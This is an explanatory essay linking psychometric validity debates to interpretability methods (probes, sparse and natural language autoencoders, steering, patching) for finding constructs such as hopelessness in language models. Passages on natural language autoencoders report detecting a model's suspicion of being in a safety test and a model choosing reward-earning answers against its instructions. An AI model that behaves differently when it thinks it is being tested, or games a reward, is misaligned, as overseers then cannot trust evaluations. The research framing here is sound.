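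Some researchers have responded by improving the tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task, both altered so that people had to process the conflicting information. Both gave reliable scores in under 100 trials. But scores that are consistent within one session may still differ between sessions. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports an average reliability of 0.82 for the Stroop effect on response times when researchers compared two halves of one session's trials, and 0.43 when they compared separate sessions.

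Noise may not be the main problem either. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, reanalysed six datasets with a method that accounted for trial-by-trial noise and separated how fast people take in evidence from how cautiously they answer. Measures of attentional control still failed to correlate with one another or to form a factor. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed* argues that the common factor is only the speed at which people take in information. Defenders of the nested model think the factor is the ability to keep a goal in mind and act on it despite distraction. This disagreement matters more than the number of factors because the two sides would look for different things in a brain or a network.

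None of this shows that people lack inhibition, because factor analysis describes how people differ. If everybody could suppress a habitual response equally well, there would be no inhibition factor, even though everybody would still have inhibition. For the same reason, a factor found across people need not correspond to a part inside any one of them.

### Beck's levels and Young's questionnaire

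Beck's theory divides a person's thinking into three levels. At the deepest level, the man in the first section who blamed himself for a late bus may hold the core belief "I am incapable". Intermediate beliefs, above this, are the rules and assumptions that help him live with it, such as "If I don't apply, I can't fail". Automatic thoughts, at the surface, are the brief thoughts he has in a particular situation. Cognitive therapists usually start with these, because patients can learn to notice them.

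Jeffrey Young, who trained with Beck, listed "early maladaptive schemas" that he thought people acquire in childhood, including abandonment, mistrust and failure. On the Young Schema Questionnaire, people rate how well statements about these themes describe them. Researchers have broadly recovered his list, but not exactly. *The Schema Questionnaire* (Schmidt, Joiner and colleagues, 1995) tested an early version with 16 proposed schemas and found 13 factors in students and 15 in patients. Young later extended the list to 18 schemas and grouped them into five domains. *A New Look at the Schema Therapy Model* (Bach, Lockwood and Young, 2018) proposed four domains instead.

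Researchers dispute how many schemas there are. It is even harder to show with a questionnaire that a schema is a lasting structure, because people's current mood affects their answers. When patients recover from depression, their agreement with negative statements about themselves tends to fall towards normal, so these beliefs may be only a symptom of depression. Beck answered that schemas lie dormant until something activates them.

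To test that answer, researchers make people briefly sad, for instance with music or an unhappy memory, and see which beliefs they then endorse. Miranda, Persons and Byers (1990), in *Endorsement of Dysfunctional Beliefs Depends on Current Mood State*, found that people who had been depressed before endorsed more dysfunctional beliefs when their mood was worse, but people with no such history did not. Segal, Kennedy and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Reactivity to Sad Mood Provocation and the Prediction of Depressive Relapse*, followed recovered patients for 18 months. Those whose dysfunctional beliefs rose most after the sad mood were more likely to relapse. But van Rijsbergen and colleagues (2013), in *Mood Reactivity Rather Than Cognitive Reactivity Is Predictive of Depressive Relapse*, followed patients for five and a half years and found that the change in mood predicted relapse and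 the change in beliefs did not.

The mood studies support a real difference between people who have been depressed and people who have not, but they are weaker evidence that a stored belief causes it. Past depression may instead have strengthened the link between sadness and self-critical thoughts, so that either one brings on the other without any underlying core belief.

Memory researchers use "schema" in a different sense from Beck's. Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, argued in *Remembering* (1932) that people use organised past experience to rebuild memories. He used this to explain why English readers made a Native American story more conventional each time they retold it. In *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places* (1981), Brewer and Treyens left people briefly in an office, then asked what was in it. Some remembered books, although there were none. The schema here is general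 knowledge of what offices contain, which almost everyone has. Evidence for it is not evidence for core beliefs about the self. Beck's schemas probably do work partly by the same means, since a man who believes he is incapable may fill gaps in his memory with failures.

### What 1,030 symptom profiles imply

In *Depression Is Not a Consistent Syndrome*, Fried and Nesse (2015) counted the 1,030 symptom profiles that Zhu and colleagues cite. The profiles come from patients in STAR*D, a large American trial of depression treatments. Fewer than 2 per cent of the patients had the most common profile, and about half of the profiles appeared in only one patient each.

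The usual diagnostic rule requires at least five of nine symptoms, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 combinations of five or more symptoms, 29 include neither low mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227. Fried and Nesse could find more than 227 profiles because they counted separately some symptoms that fall under the same criterion. Sleeping too little and sleeping too much, for example, meet the same diagnostic criterion but are different problems.

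It is tempting to conclude that no single variable lies behind depression, but the count alone does not show this. Twelve symptoms that are each present or absent allow 4,096 combinations. Suppose that one underlying severity made all twelve more likely. Chance would still scatter patients across a great many combinations. What the common-cause view predicts is that severity explains why symptoms occur together. In symbols, if $\theta$ is severity and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are two symptoms,

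$$P(s_i, s_j \mid \theta) = P(s_i \mid \theta)\,P(s_j \mid \theta).$$

Among patients who are equally severe, knowing that someone feels guilty should reveal nothing more about whether that person sleeps badly.

Depression scales do not fit this prediction well. In *Measuring Depression Over Time . . . or Not?*, Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016) examined four common rating scales and found that none measured a single dimension. The structure of the scales also changed over time, so the same drop in a patient's total score may mean different things at different points in the score's range. The network theory of disorder predicts the remaining links between symptoms, but several underlying variables could also produce them.

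Fried (2017), in *The 52 Symptoms of Major Depression*, compared seven widely used depression scales and counted 52 different symptoms. Only 12 per cent of the symptoms appeared in all seven scales, and 40 per cent appeared in just one. Two researchers who validate a "depression feature" against different scales could therefore be validating it against noticeably different sets of symptoms.

In about 2010, the US National Institute of Mental Health proposed an alternative, the Research Domain Criteria. Researchers who use this framework study basic processes rather than diagnoses. These processes include responses to reward, responses to loss and cognitive control, and each may be disturbed in several disorders. Researchers study each process at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and self-report, and treat it as a range from normal to abnormal.

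Two patients with the same diagnosis may need different explanations if one no longer enjoys anything and the other is consumed by guilt. The framework lets researchers look for those explanations separately. Researchers who study cognitive control instead of depression also avoid relying on a loosely defined syndrome, but they often measure cognitive control with the Stroop and flanker tasks, which give unreliable scores.

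### Predictions to test in a network

Almost everyone does worse when a habitual answer competes with the one the instructions require. The safest prediction about executive function is therefore that a network with something like human control should do worse too. Removing the components responsible for control should harm performance on conflicting items much more than on matching ones. Because of task impurity, the researcher would have to repeat this test with other material, such as arrows or digits, since components that matter only for colour words are probably specific to processing those words.

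The human data give no strong reason to expect a separate inhibition component, so failing to find one would mean little. Researchers cannot test the three-factor model with a single network. They would have to give a set of tasks to many different networks and see which scores rise and fall together.

Beck's levels imply a bolder prediction. Changing a core belief should alter automatic thoughts about work, friends and even late buses, while changing one automatic thought should leave most of the others unchanged. If schemas can also lie dormant, activity related to the belief should be low during a neutral conversation and rise after a setback that fits it. General knowledge about insecure people could produce some of this, just as knowledge of offices leads people to remember books that weren't there. A researcher could check by also asking the network about other people, because a core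 belief about the self should affect its predictions about itself much more than its predictions about a confident stranger.

Depression as a whole gives a weaker prediction about a model's internal features, because psychiatrists disagree about whether it is a single underlying condition. Its individual symptoms are better targets, and a feature for guilt should at least respond differently from a feature for insomnia. But a neural network allows a test that nobody can run on patients, of the view that the symptoms share a common cause. If one direction in the model's activations represents that cause, strengthening it should raise all the symptom features together, and holding it constant should remove most of the correlation between them.

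## How researchers look for a construct inside a network, and how they can be misled

To test predictions like these, a researcher has to find a candidate feature among a model's activations and then change it while the model runs. Finding the feature can show that the model encodes hopelessness, and changing it can show that the model uses what it encodes. No single method can show that the model is hopeless, even in the functional sense, because that claim is about a lasting pattern across many situations.

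### Probes and contrasts between texts

A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property from activations. Suppose clinicians have labelled 1,000 diary entries as hopeless or not. A researcher runs each entry through the language model, records the residual stream $h$ at one layer, and chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{hopeless} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

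fits the labels as well as possible. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The researcher then checks the probe on entries held back from the fitting. If it does well, the activations carry information related to the labels.

The weights $w$ define a direction. A simpler way to get one is to subtract the average activations for two sets of texts:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{hopeless}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}$$

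Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used this method to find directions for 16 traits, such as loneliness and satisfaction with life. They filled prompts with questionnaire answers, setting those for one trait to their maximum or minimum and choosing the rest at random so that other traits would average out.

Both methods test only what a network encodes, and they can give different results for the same network. In the instruct version of Qwen 2.5 14B, the similarities between the 16 trait directions correlated 0.66 with the correlations between the same traits in 272 Taiwanese students, compared with 0.13 in the base version. Probes recovered the students' pattern almost equally well from both versions, at 0.84 and 0.82. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat "decodable" and "organised as in people" as separate findings, and take neither as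 evidence that the model uses these directions when it answers.

### A hopelessness direction that responds to anger

The contrast texts largely determine what a difference of means measures. Suppose a model has only two activations. One rises with how unpleasant a text is and the other with how closed the future seems, but the researcher doesn't know this. The table gives invented averages for three kinds of text, along with their scores on two directions.

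| Text | Average activations | Score on the direction found with cheerful text | Score on the direction found with angry text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | (3, 1.75) | 3.37 | 1.75 |
| Cheerful | (−3, 0) | −2.88 | 0 |
| Angry | (3, 0) | 2.88 | 0 |

Subtracting the cheerful vector from the hopeless one gives (6, 1.75), and dividing by its length, 6.25, gives the direction (0.96, 0.28). Hopeless text scores 3.37 on this direction, angry text 2.88 and cheerful text −2.88. Because angry text scores almost as high as hopeless text, the direction mostly represents unpleasantness. A researcher who looks only at the hopeless and cheerful scores may well call it a hopelessness direction.

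With angry text as the contrast, the difference is (0, 1.75), which gives the direction (0, 1). Angry and cheerful text both score 0 on this direction. The two "hopelessness directions" are about 74 degrees apart, even though they come from the same hopeless texts.

In a real model, even the second direction might not represent hopelessness. Angry writing is usually more energetic than hopeless writing, so the contrast could pick out listlessness instead. Subtraction removes only what the two sets of texts have in common, so a researcher needs to compare hopeless writing with several other kinds, including writing that expresses grief, fatigue and calm pessimism, before they can safely call the direction "hopelessness".

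### Finding features without labels

Probes and contrasts can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few units out of many, without any labels. In the form that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes unit activities $z$, rebuilds the activations from them as $\hat h$, and learns by minimising a loss:

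$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the units, which pushes most of them to zero. A variant called TopK instead keeps only the $k$ most active units. Each unit has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A researcher, or more often another language model, labels a unit by reading the texts that activate it most. An SAE unit that responds to diary entries that express hopelessness is again evidence of encoding, and its label is an inference from examples.

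Natural language autoencoders put activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic. A verbaliser $V$ writes a description of an activation vector, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the error

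$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|_2^2.$$

The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Researchers can read the results immediately, and Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

The descriptions also include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific claims, and that claims which recurred at several positions in the text were more reliable. Training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activations, and the verbaliser is a language model that can already imitate how despairing people talk. If it describes someone as feeling worthless, that person could be the diarist, the model or a stock character, although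 Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes activations as encoding Claude's thoughts.

Nobody can check such a description directly against the model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether their measure of suspicion of being tested changed as expected, as Cronbach and Meehl would have recommended. Descriptions mentioned a test more often when Claude was in a safety evaluation than when it was doing ordinary work, and less often after the researchers made the evaluation more realistic. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it had probably detected the topic rather than suspicion. A hopelessness measure could be wrong in the same way whenever a user talks about hopelessness.

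### Steering, ablation and patching

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If a larger $\alpha$ makes the model more pessimistic about the struggling bakery, this is evidence that the model can use the direction. The researcher also has to try random directions of the same length, because any large disturbance may change the answer. In the invented model, steering along (0.96, 0.28) changes both the unpleasantness activation and the closed-future activation, the first more than three times as much as the second. A more pessimistic forecast would not show which of these changes caused it.

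With natural language autoencoders, researchers can steer a model by editing text descriptions of its activations. In one test, Claude was asked for an odd number while its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations, and steered Claude with the difference between the edited and original versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The same method changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time.

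Some features a model encodes have little influence on what it writes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Even successful steering shows only that later layers respond to altered activations, and steering may alter them more than any real text would.

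Ablation tests whether the model relies on a direction in normal operation. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along it:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

If removing the direction stops a hopeless diary from making the bakery forecast gloomier, the model was probably using that direction. In the invented model, removing (0.96, 0.28) moves hopeless text to about (−0.24, 0.81) and angry text to (0.24, −0.81). Later layers could still tell the two apart, so the diary might still make the forecast gloomier, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model makes no use of hopelessness.

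Activation patching compares two runs. The researcher gives the model a hopeless diary entry and a neutral rewrite, each followed by the question about the bakery. Then the researcher repeats the neutral run with some activations copied from the hopeless one. Let $m$ be the model's preference for answering "no" over "yes", measured on the raw scores (logits) that it later turns into probabilities. The recovery ratio is

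$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{neutral}}}{m_{\text{hopeless}} - m_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

If $m$ is 2 in the hopeless run, −1 in the neutral run and 0.5 after patching, $R$ is 1.5/3, or 0.5, so the copied activations were enough to produce half of the diary's effect on the answer. A researcher can also patch a single direction by replacing only the part of $h$ that lies along it.

These three methods help test whether the model uses a representation of hopelessness. To support the claim that the model is functionally hopeless, the same intervention would have to produce the whole lasting pattern that the theory predicts, not just a more pessimistic forecast.

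### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, so that a probe could succeed only by remembering which tag went with which word. They defined

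$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26.0. On the part-of-speech scores alone, the two probes would have looked equally informative. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second had the higher selectivity, at 31.4 against 26.0.

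*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what the control measures. Its method, which obtains the answers by prompting the model, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper proposes that activations may carry information that also helps with the random task. This is a fair objection, because activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, and in the random task the word determines the tag. Selectivity is better for comparing probes on the same activations than as an absolute score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes only that, when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something else.

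A good control probe can use the same shortcut that the real probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

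A probe trained on diary entries is most likely to find a shortcut in vocabulary, for example by counting words such as "pointless". Shuffling labels across all the entries would not reveal this. A better control would shuffle them only among entries with similar numbers of negative words.

Fitting a probe can also distort results when the information is real. Hsu and colleagues measured how strongly traits correlated in their probes' predictions relative to the students' own answers, with 1 meaning equally strongly. The figure for Llama 8B Instruct was 1.70. It fell to 0.25 when they shuffled the activations, which is good evidence that the activations carried information about individual students. But when they ran the same procedure on artificial data with the students' correlations built in, the figure was about 1.0 with little noise and about 1.5 with a lot. This means the probe produced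 some of the apparent exaggeration in the model.

### What random networks can produce

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and recommends running the same analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism being studied.

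The paper's own salmon was BERT, a Google language model, with all its weights set at random. Probes still predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative with better than chance accuracy. In a larger test on 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of the network. The comparison uses

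$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1},$$

where $B$ is the number of random networks. With 20 of them the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not be expensive.

BERT may still encode sentiment even if a probe can also detect it in a random network. Words enter a random network as distinct lists of numbers and come out scrambled but still distinguishable, so a probe can pick out "awful" from either network. Comparing the two shows how much training adds, which is sometimes a good deal. In a test of locating places on the globe, probes on the later layers of Pythia-160m, a small trained model, clearly beat probes on versions with the same word representations but random layers. If a hopelessness probe does no better on a trained network than on a random one, it is probably just detecting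 gloomy words.

SAEs can be misleading in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each SAE unit, and the researchers scored how well the explanation predicted which words would activate the unit. Trained and random networks often received similar scores, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when they replaced each word's representation with new noise at every occurrence.

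The units did differ in abstractness. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring abstractness as well as interpretability. A unit that responds only to the word "hopeless" could come from a random network, but it would be much harder to explain that way if it also responded to a description of someone who sees no reason to buy next year's calendar.

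Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. Autoencoders with some components fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when individual units had to identify concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used units to edit the model's knowledge. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the units match features of the model. The results don't show that training an autoencoder is useless, because the other components could still learn and, in one version, each unit's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start.

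Korznikov and colleagues tested how many true features an SAE recovers by building artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three types found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. The SAEs mostly missed the rare directions. If hopelessness is rare in the text used to train an SAE, failing to find a unit for it is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

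### Whether a feature comes back

Training an SAE begins from random weights, so a careful researcher trains several and checks whether the same units reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 units, trained identically on one layer of Llama 3 8B except for their random starting weights, shared only 30 per cent of their features. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not a definitive list of the features a model uses.

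More recent work makes this less worrying. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a unit as reappearing if another SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because they used a different model and SAEs of a different size. More usefully, the paper found that units tended to reappear either almost always or almost never. Removing stable units damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, which mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

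Together, however, the unstable units covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, which suggests that each SAE had divided the region differently. If a hopelessness unit does not reappear in another SAE but its region does, the researcher should study the region and not treat the unit as a natural part of the model.

### Patches that open a new route

Patching seems safer than reading activations, because it changes behaviour. But the patch itself can create the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies a number $x$ from input to output:

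$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The number reaches the output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is 0 for every input. If we patch the run with $x = 1$ from a run with $x = 5$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output of the $x = 5$ run, even though the patch didn't change $h_3$, the unit that normally carries the number. The difference between the runs along the patched direction came from $h_1$, and the patch used it to switch on $h_2$.

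They found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is Mary. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, so a score above 100 per cent meant the preference had reversed. Patching one whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference (−8 per cent), but patching a single direction inside that layer, found by optimisation, reduced it by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

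Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that the check also rejects genuine directions. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the number in the three-unit network, but when they removed its disconnected part, the patch kept only 20 per cent of its effect. They also point out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would have called a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their graded measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so shifting half of the preference matters even if the answer stays the same.

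The reply is right that the check cannot settle the matter alone, but it is still suspicious when patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has none. Either the patch activated a pathway that the model does not normally use, or the layer contains two effects that usually cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely to be common. A researcher who patches a hopelessness direction should therefore also patch the whole component. It is also safer to look in the residual stream than inside an MLP.

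### Several explanations that all fit

Suppose a network copies its input into two units, A and B, and switches its output on if either is on. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" both predict the output perfectly and are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to show why ablation can miss a cause. A more informative experiment is to keep the input off and switch on each unit alone. The output comes on in both cases, so the network must be using both units.

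Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search completely. One network, with two layers of three units, had learned to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Many parts of the network could do the task perfectly on their own, and each had several consistent interpretations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms, and each matched several places in the network with a perfect score on a demanding patching test.

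Large language models may allow fewer competing explanations, since each component has to serve many tasks, but nobody can search them completely to check. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Testing a psychiatric theory, however, requires distinguishing it from its rivals. In Beck's theory, a belief about the self produces gloomy thoughts, but a rival theory might attribute both the belief and the thoughts to a general low mood. An experiment that fits both theories equally well is not much use for choosing between them. Researchers need an intervention for which the two theories predict different results, such as changing the belief while holding the mood direction constant.

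### Inferring a state from an active feature

Brain researchers have long worried about a mistake called reverse inference. For example, a researcher knows that a brain region is active when people are afraid, sees it active in somebody new, and concludes that this person is afraid. The argument fails if the region is also active in other states, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that brain systems rarely correspond to a single mental function.

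Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If $A$ means that a feature is active and $H$ that the text is hopeless,

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose the feature is active in 90 per cent of hopeless diary entries and in 30 per cent of the rest, because it also responds to grief and anger. If 10 per cent of all entries are hopeless, an entry in which the feature is active has a $0.09/(0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25$ probability of being hopeless. If the feature were active in only 5 per cent of the other entries, the probability would be about 0.67. Studies that report only how reliably a feature responds to hopeless text omit how often it responds to other text, which matters most here.

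This problem is easier to correct in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can run a feature over millions of texts and count how often it responds to something other than the construct. But even if a hopelessness feature rarely gave false alarms on diaries, its activity during a failed coding task would not justify inferring that the model is hopeless. The feature might be responding to the user's frustration or to a page of error messages.

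### Matching validity criteria to tests

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that interpretability can yet support a realist view of complex constructs in language models. The mechanisms researchers have identified are mostly for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Freiesleben would start from the web of relations that Cronbach and Meehl described and leave open whether the construct exists inside the model. That approach is sensible when researchers have only test scores. If they can also intervene on the model, they can test the relations causally, and a feature that produced most of the effects a theory predicts would make the realist view more plausible.

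The table lists tests that a proposed hopelessness feature should pass. A feature that only has to detect hopeless text does not need to pass the last one.

| Validity criterion | Test in a network | Result that would count against the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability across seeds | Refit the probe or retrain the autoencoder from several random starts | The direction or unit does not reappear |
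| Reliability across prompts | Reword the entries and instructions without changing their meaning | The feature ranks the entries differently |
| Agreement between methods | Score the same new texts with a probe, a difference of means and an autoencoder | The methods pick out different texts |
| Separation from valence | Compare hopeless text with equally unpleasant angry, grieving and frightened text | The feature scores them all alike |
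| Separation from wording | Use hopeless text without gloomy words and hopeful text that contains them, and repeat the analysis on a random network | The feature follows the words, or the random network does as well |
| Predicted effects of intervention | Strengthen, remove and patch the feature, and do the same with random directions and a general negative direction | Behaviour does not change as the theory predicts, or the other directions change it just as much |

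## Evidence from questionnaires answered by models

Outsiders can't use probes or activation patching on most commercial chatbots because they have no access to the activations, but anyone can give a chatbot a questionnaire, and many researchers have. Chatbots usually answer, and some of their scores would concern a psychiatrist. But a model trained on many accounts of anxiety could probably fill in an anxiety questionnaire convincingly even if nothing inside it resembled anxiety.

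### Anxiety scores that follow the prompt

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 with a standard questionnaire about present anxiety. It has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. With no other text, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which in a person would mean little or no anxiety. The researchers then put a first-person account of a trauma, about 300 words long, before each statement. The average rose to 67.8, where scores above 45 would indicate high anxiety in a person. It was 61.6 after an account of a road accident and 77.2 after a military one. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the average fell to 44.4. Neutral texts also raised or lowered the average, but by less.

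The emotional content of the text clearly changed GPT-4's answers, but it is much less clear that it put GPT-4 into an emotional state. Ben-Zion and colleagues sent each statement in a separate request with the story attached, so GPT-4 carried nothing over from one answer to the next, and the experiment could not show whether the effect would outlast the story. GPT-4 also rated first-person statements right after reading a first-person story, so it may have been rating the narrator rather than itself. Retelling the same events in the third person would have helped to test this. The researchers themselves call "state anxiety" a metaphor for GPT-4's reported scores.

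Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, treated chatbots as psychotherapy clients. The July 2026 version covers 525 sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini; Claude declined to play the client. A researcher playing the therapist asked each chatbot open questions about its early years, relationships and fears, and then gave it psychiatric questionnaires. The chatbots described their first training on text as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment and safety testing as betrayal, and Gemini spoke of "Algorithmic Scar Tissue".

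In one experiment, researchers kept the questions the same and varied only the interviewer's manner, with 25 sessions for each manner. Sessions ended with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety in people.

| Interviewer's manner | Mean GAD-7 score (0 to 21) | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
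| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The chatbots named the questionnaire correctly in all 100 sessions, so their high scores were not due to a failure to recognise it. In an earlier part of the study, scores also varied with how the questionnaire was presented. ChatGPT's extended thinking mode scored 12 when given one item at a time and 0 when given the whole questionnaire, while Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 and 19 respectively.

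The neutral interviewer could have failed to draw the anxiety out, since people also tell a warm therapist more than a cold one. Showing this would require some sign of anxiety other than the answers.

Khadangi and colleagues think the emotional tone of the answers depends on the interviewer but that a more stable pattern underlies it. Starting a fresh chat for every question barely changed how many of the recurring themes appeared (standardised difference 0.13, 95 per cent interval −0.15 to 0.41). When the researchers banned words such as "training", explicit mentions fell from 17.1 to 1.1 per cent of answers, but paraphrases remained. They call the pattern an "alignment conflict schema", organised around training, evaluation and constraint, and do not claim that it is conscious or located in a particular part of the network.

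This is a much thinner schema than Beck's. Developers do train, evaluate and constrain chatbots, so a chatbot that answers questions about itself accurately will keep returning to these subjects. The themes that would interest a clinician, emotional ones such as shame, fell from 1.78 per answer with the warm interviewer to 0.40 with the neutral one, while matter-of-fact themes rose from 1.99 to 2.54. Khadangi and colleagues argue that role play cannot explain the full pattern, but their summary of ten tests marks none of the results as inconsistent with role play.

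### When the same score means the same thing

Comparing a chatbot's 13.1 with human norms assumes that the items relate to anxiety in the same way in chatbots and people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Suppose the expected score on an item in group $g$ depends on the construct $F$ as follows:

$$E(x \mid F, g) = \tau_g + \lambda_g F$$

Here $\lambda_g$ is the item's loading on the construct and $\tau_g$ is the score when $F$ is zero. If $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ in people, and $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$ in a chatbot, then a score of 1.5 means $F = 1$ in a person and $F = 2$ in the chatbot. If the chatbot's $\lambda$ were zero, its score would carry no information about $F$.

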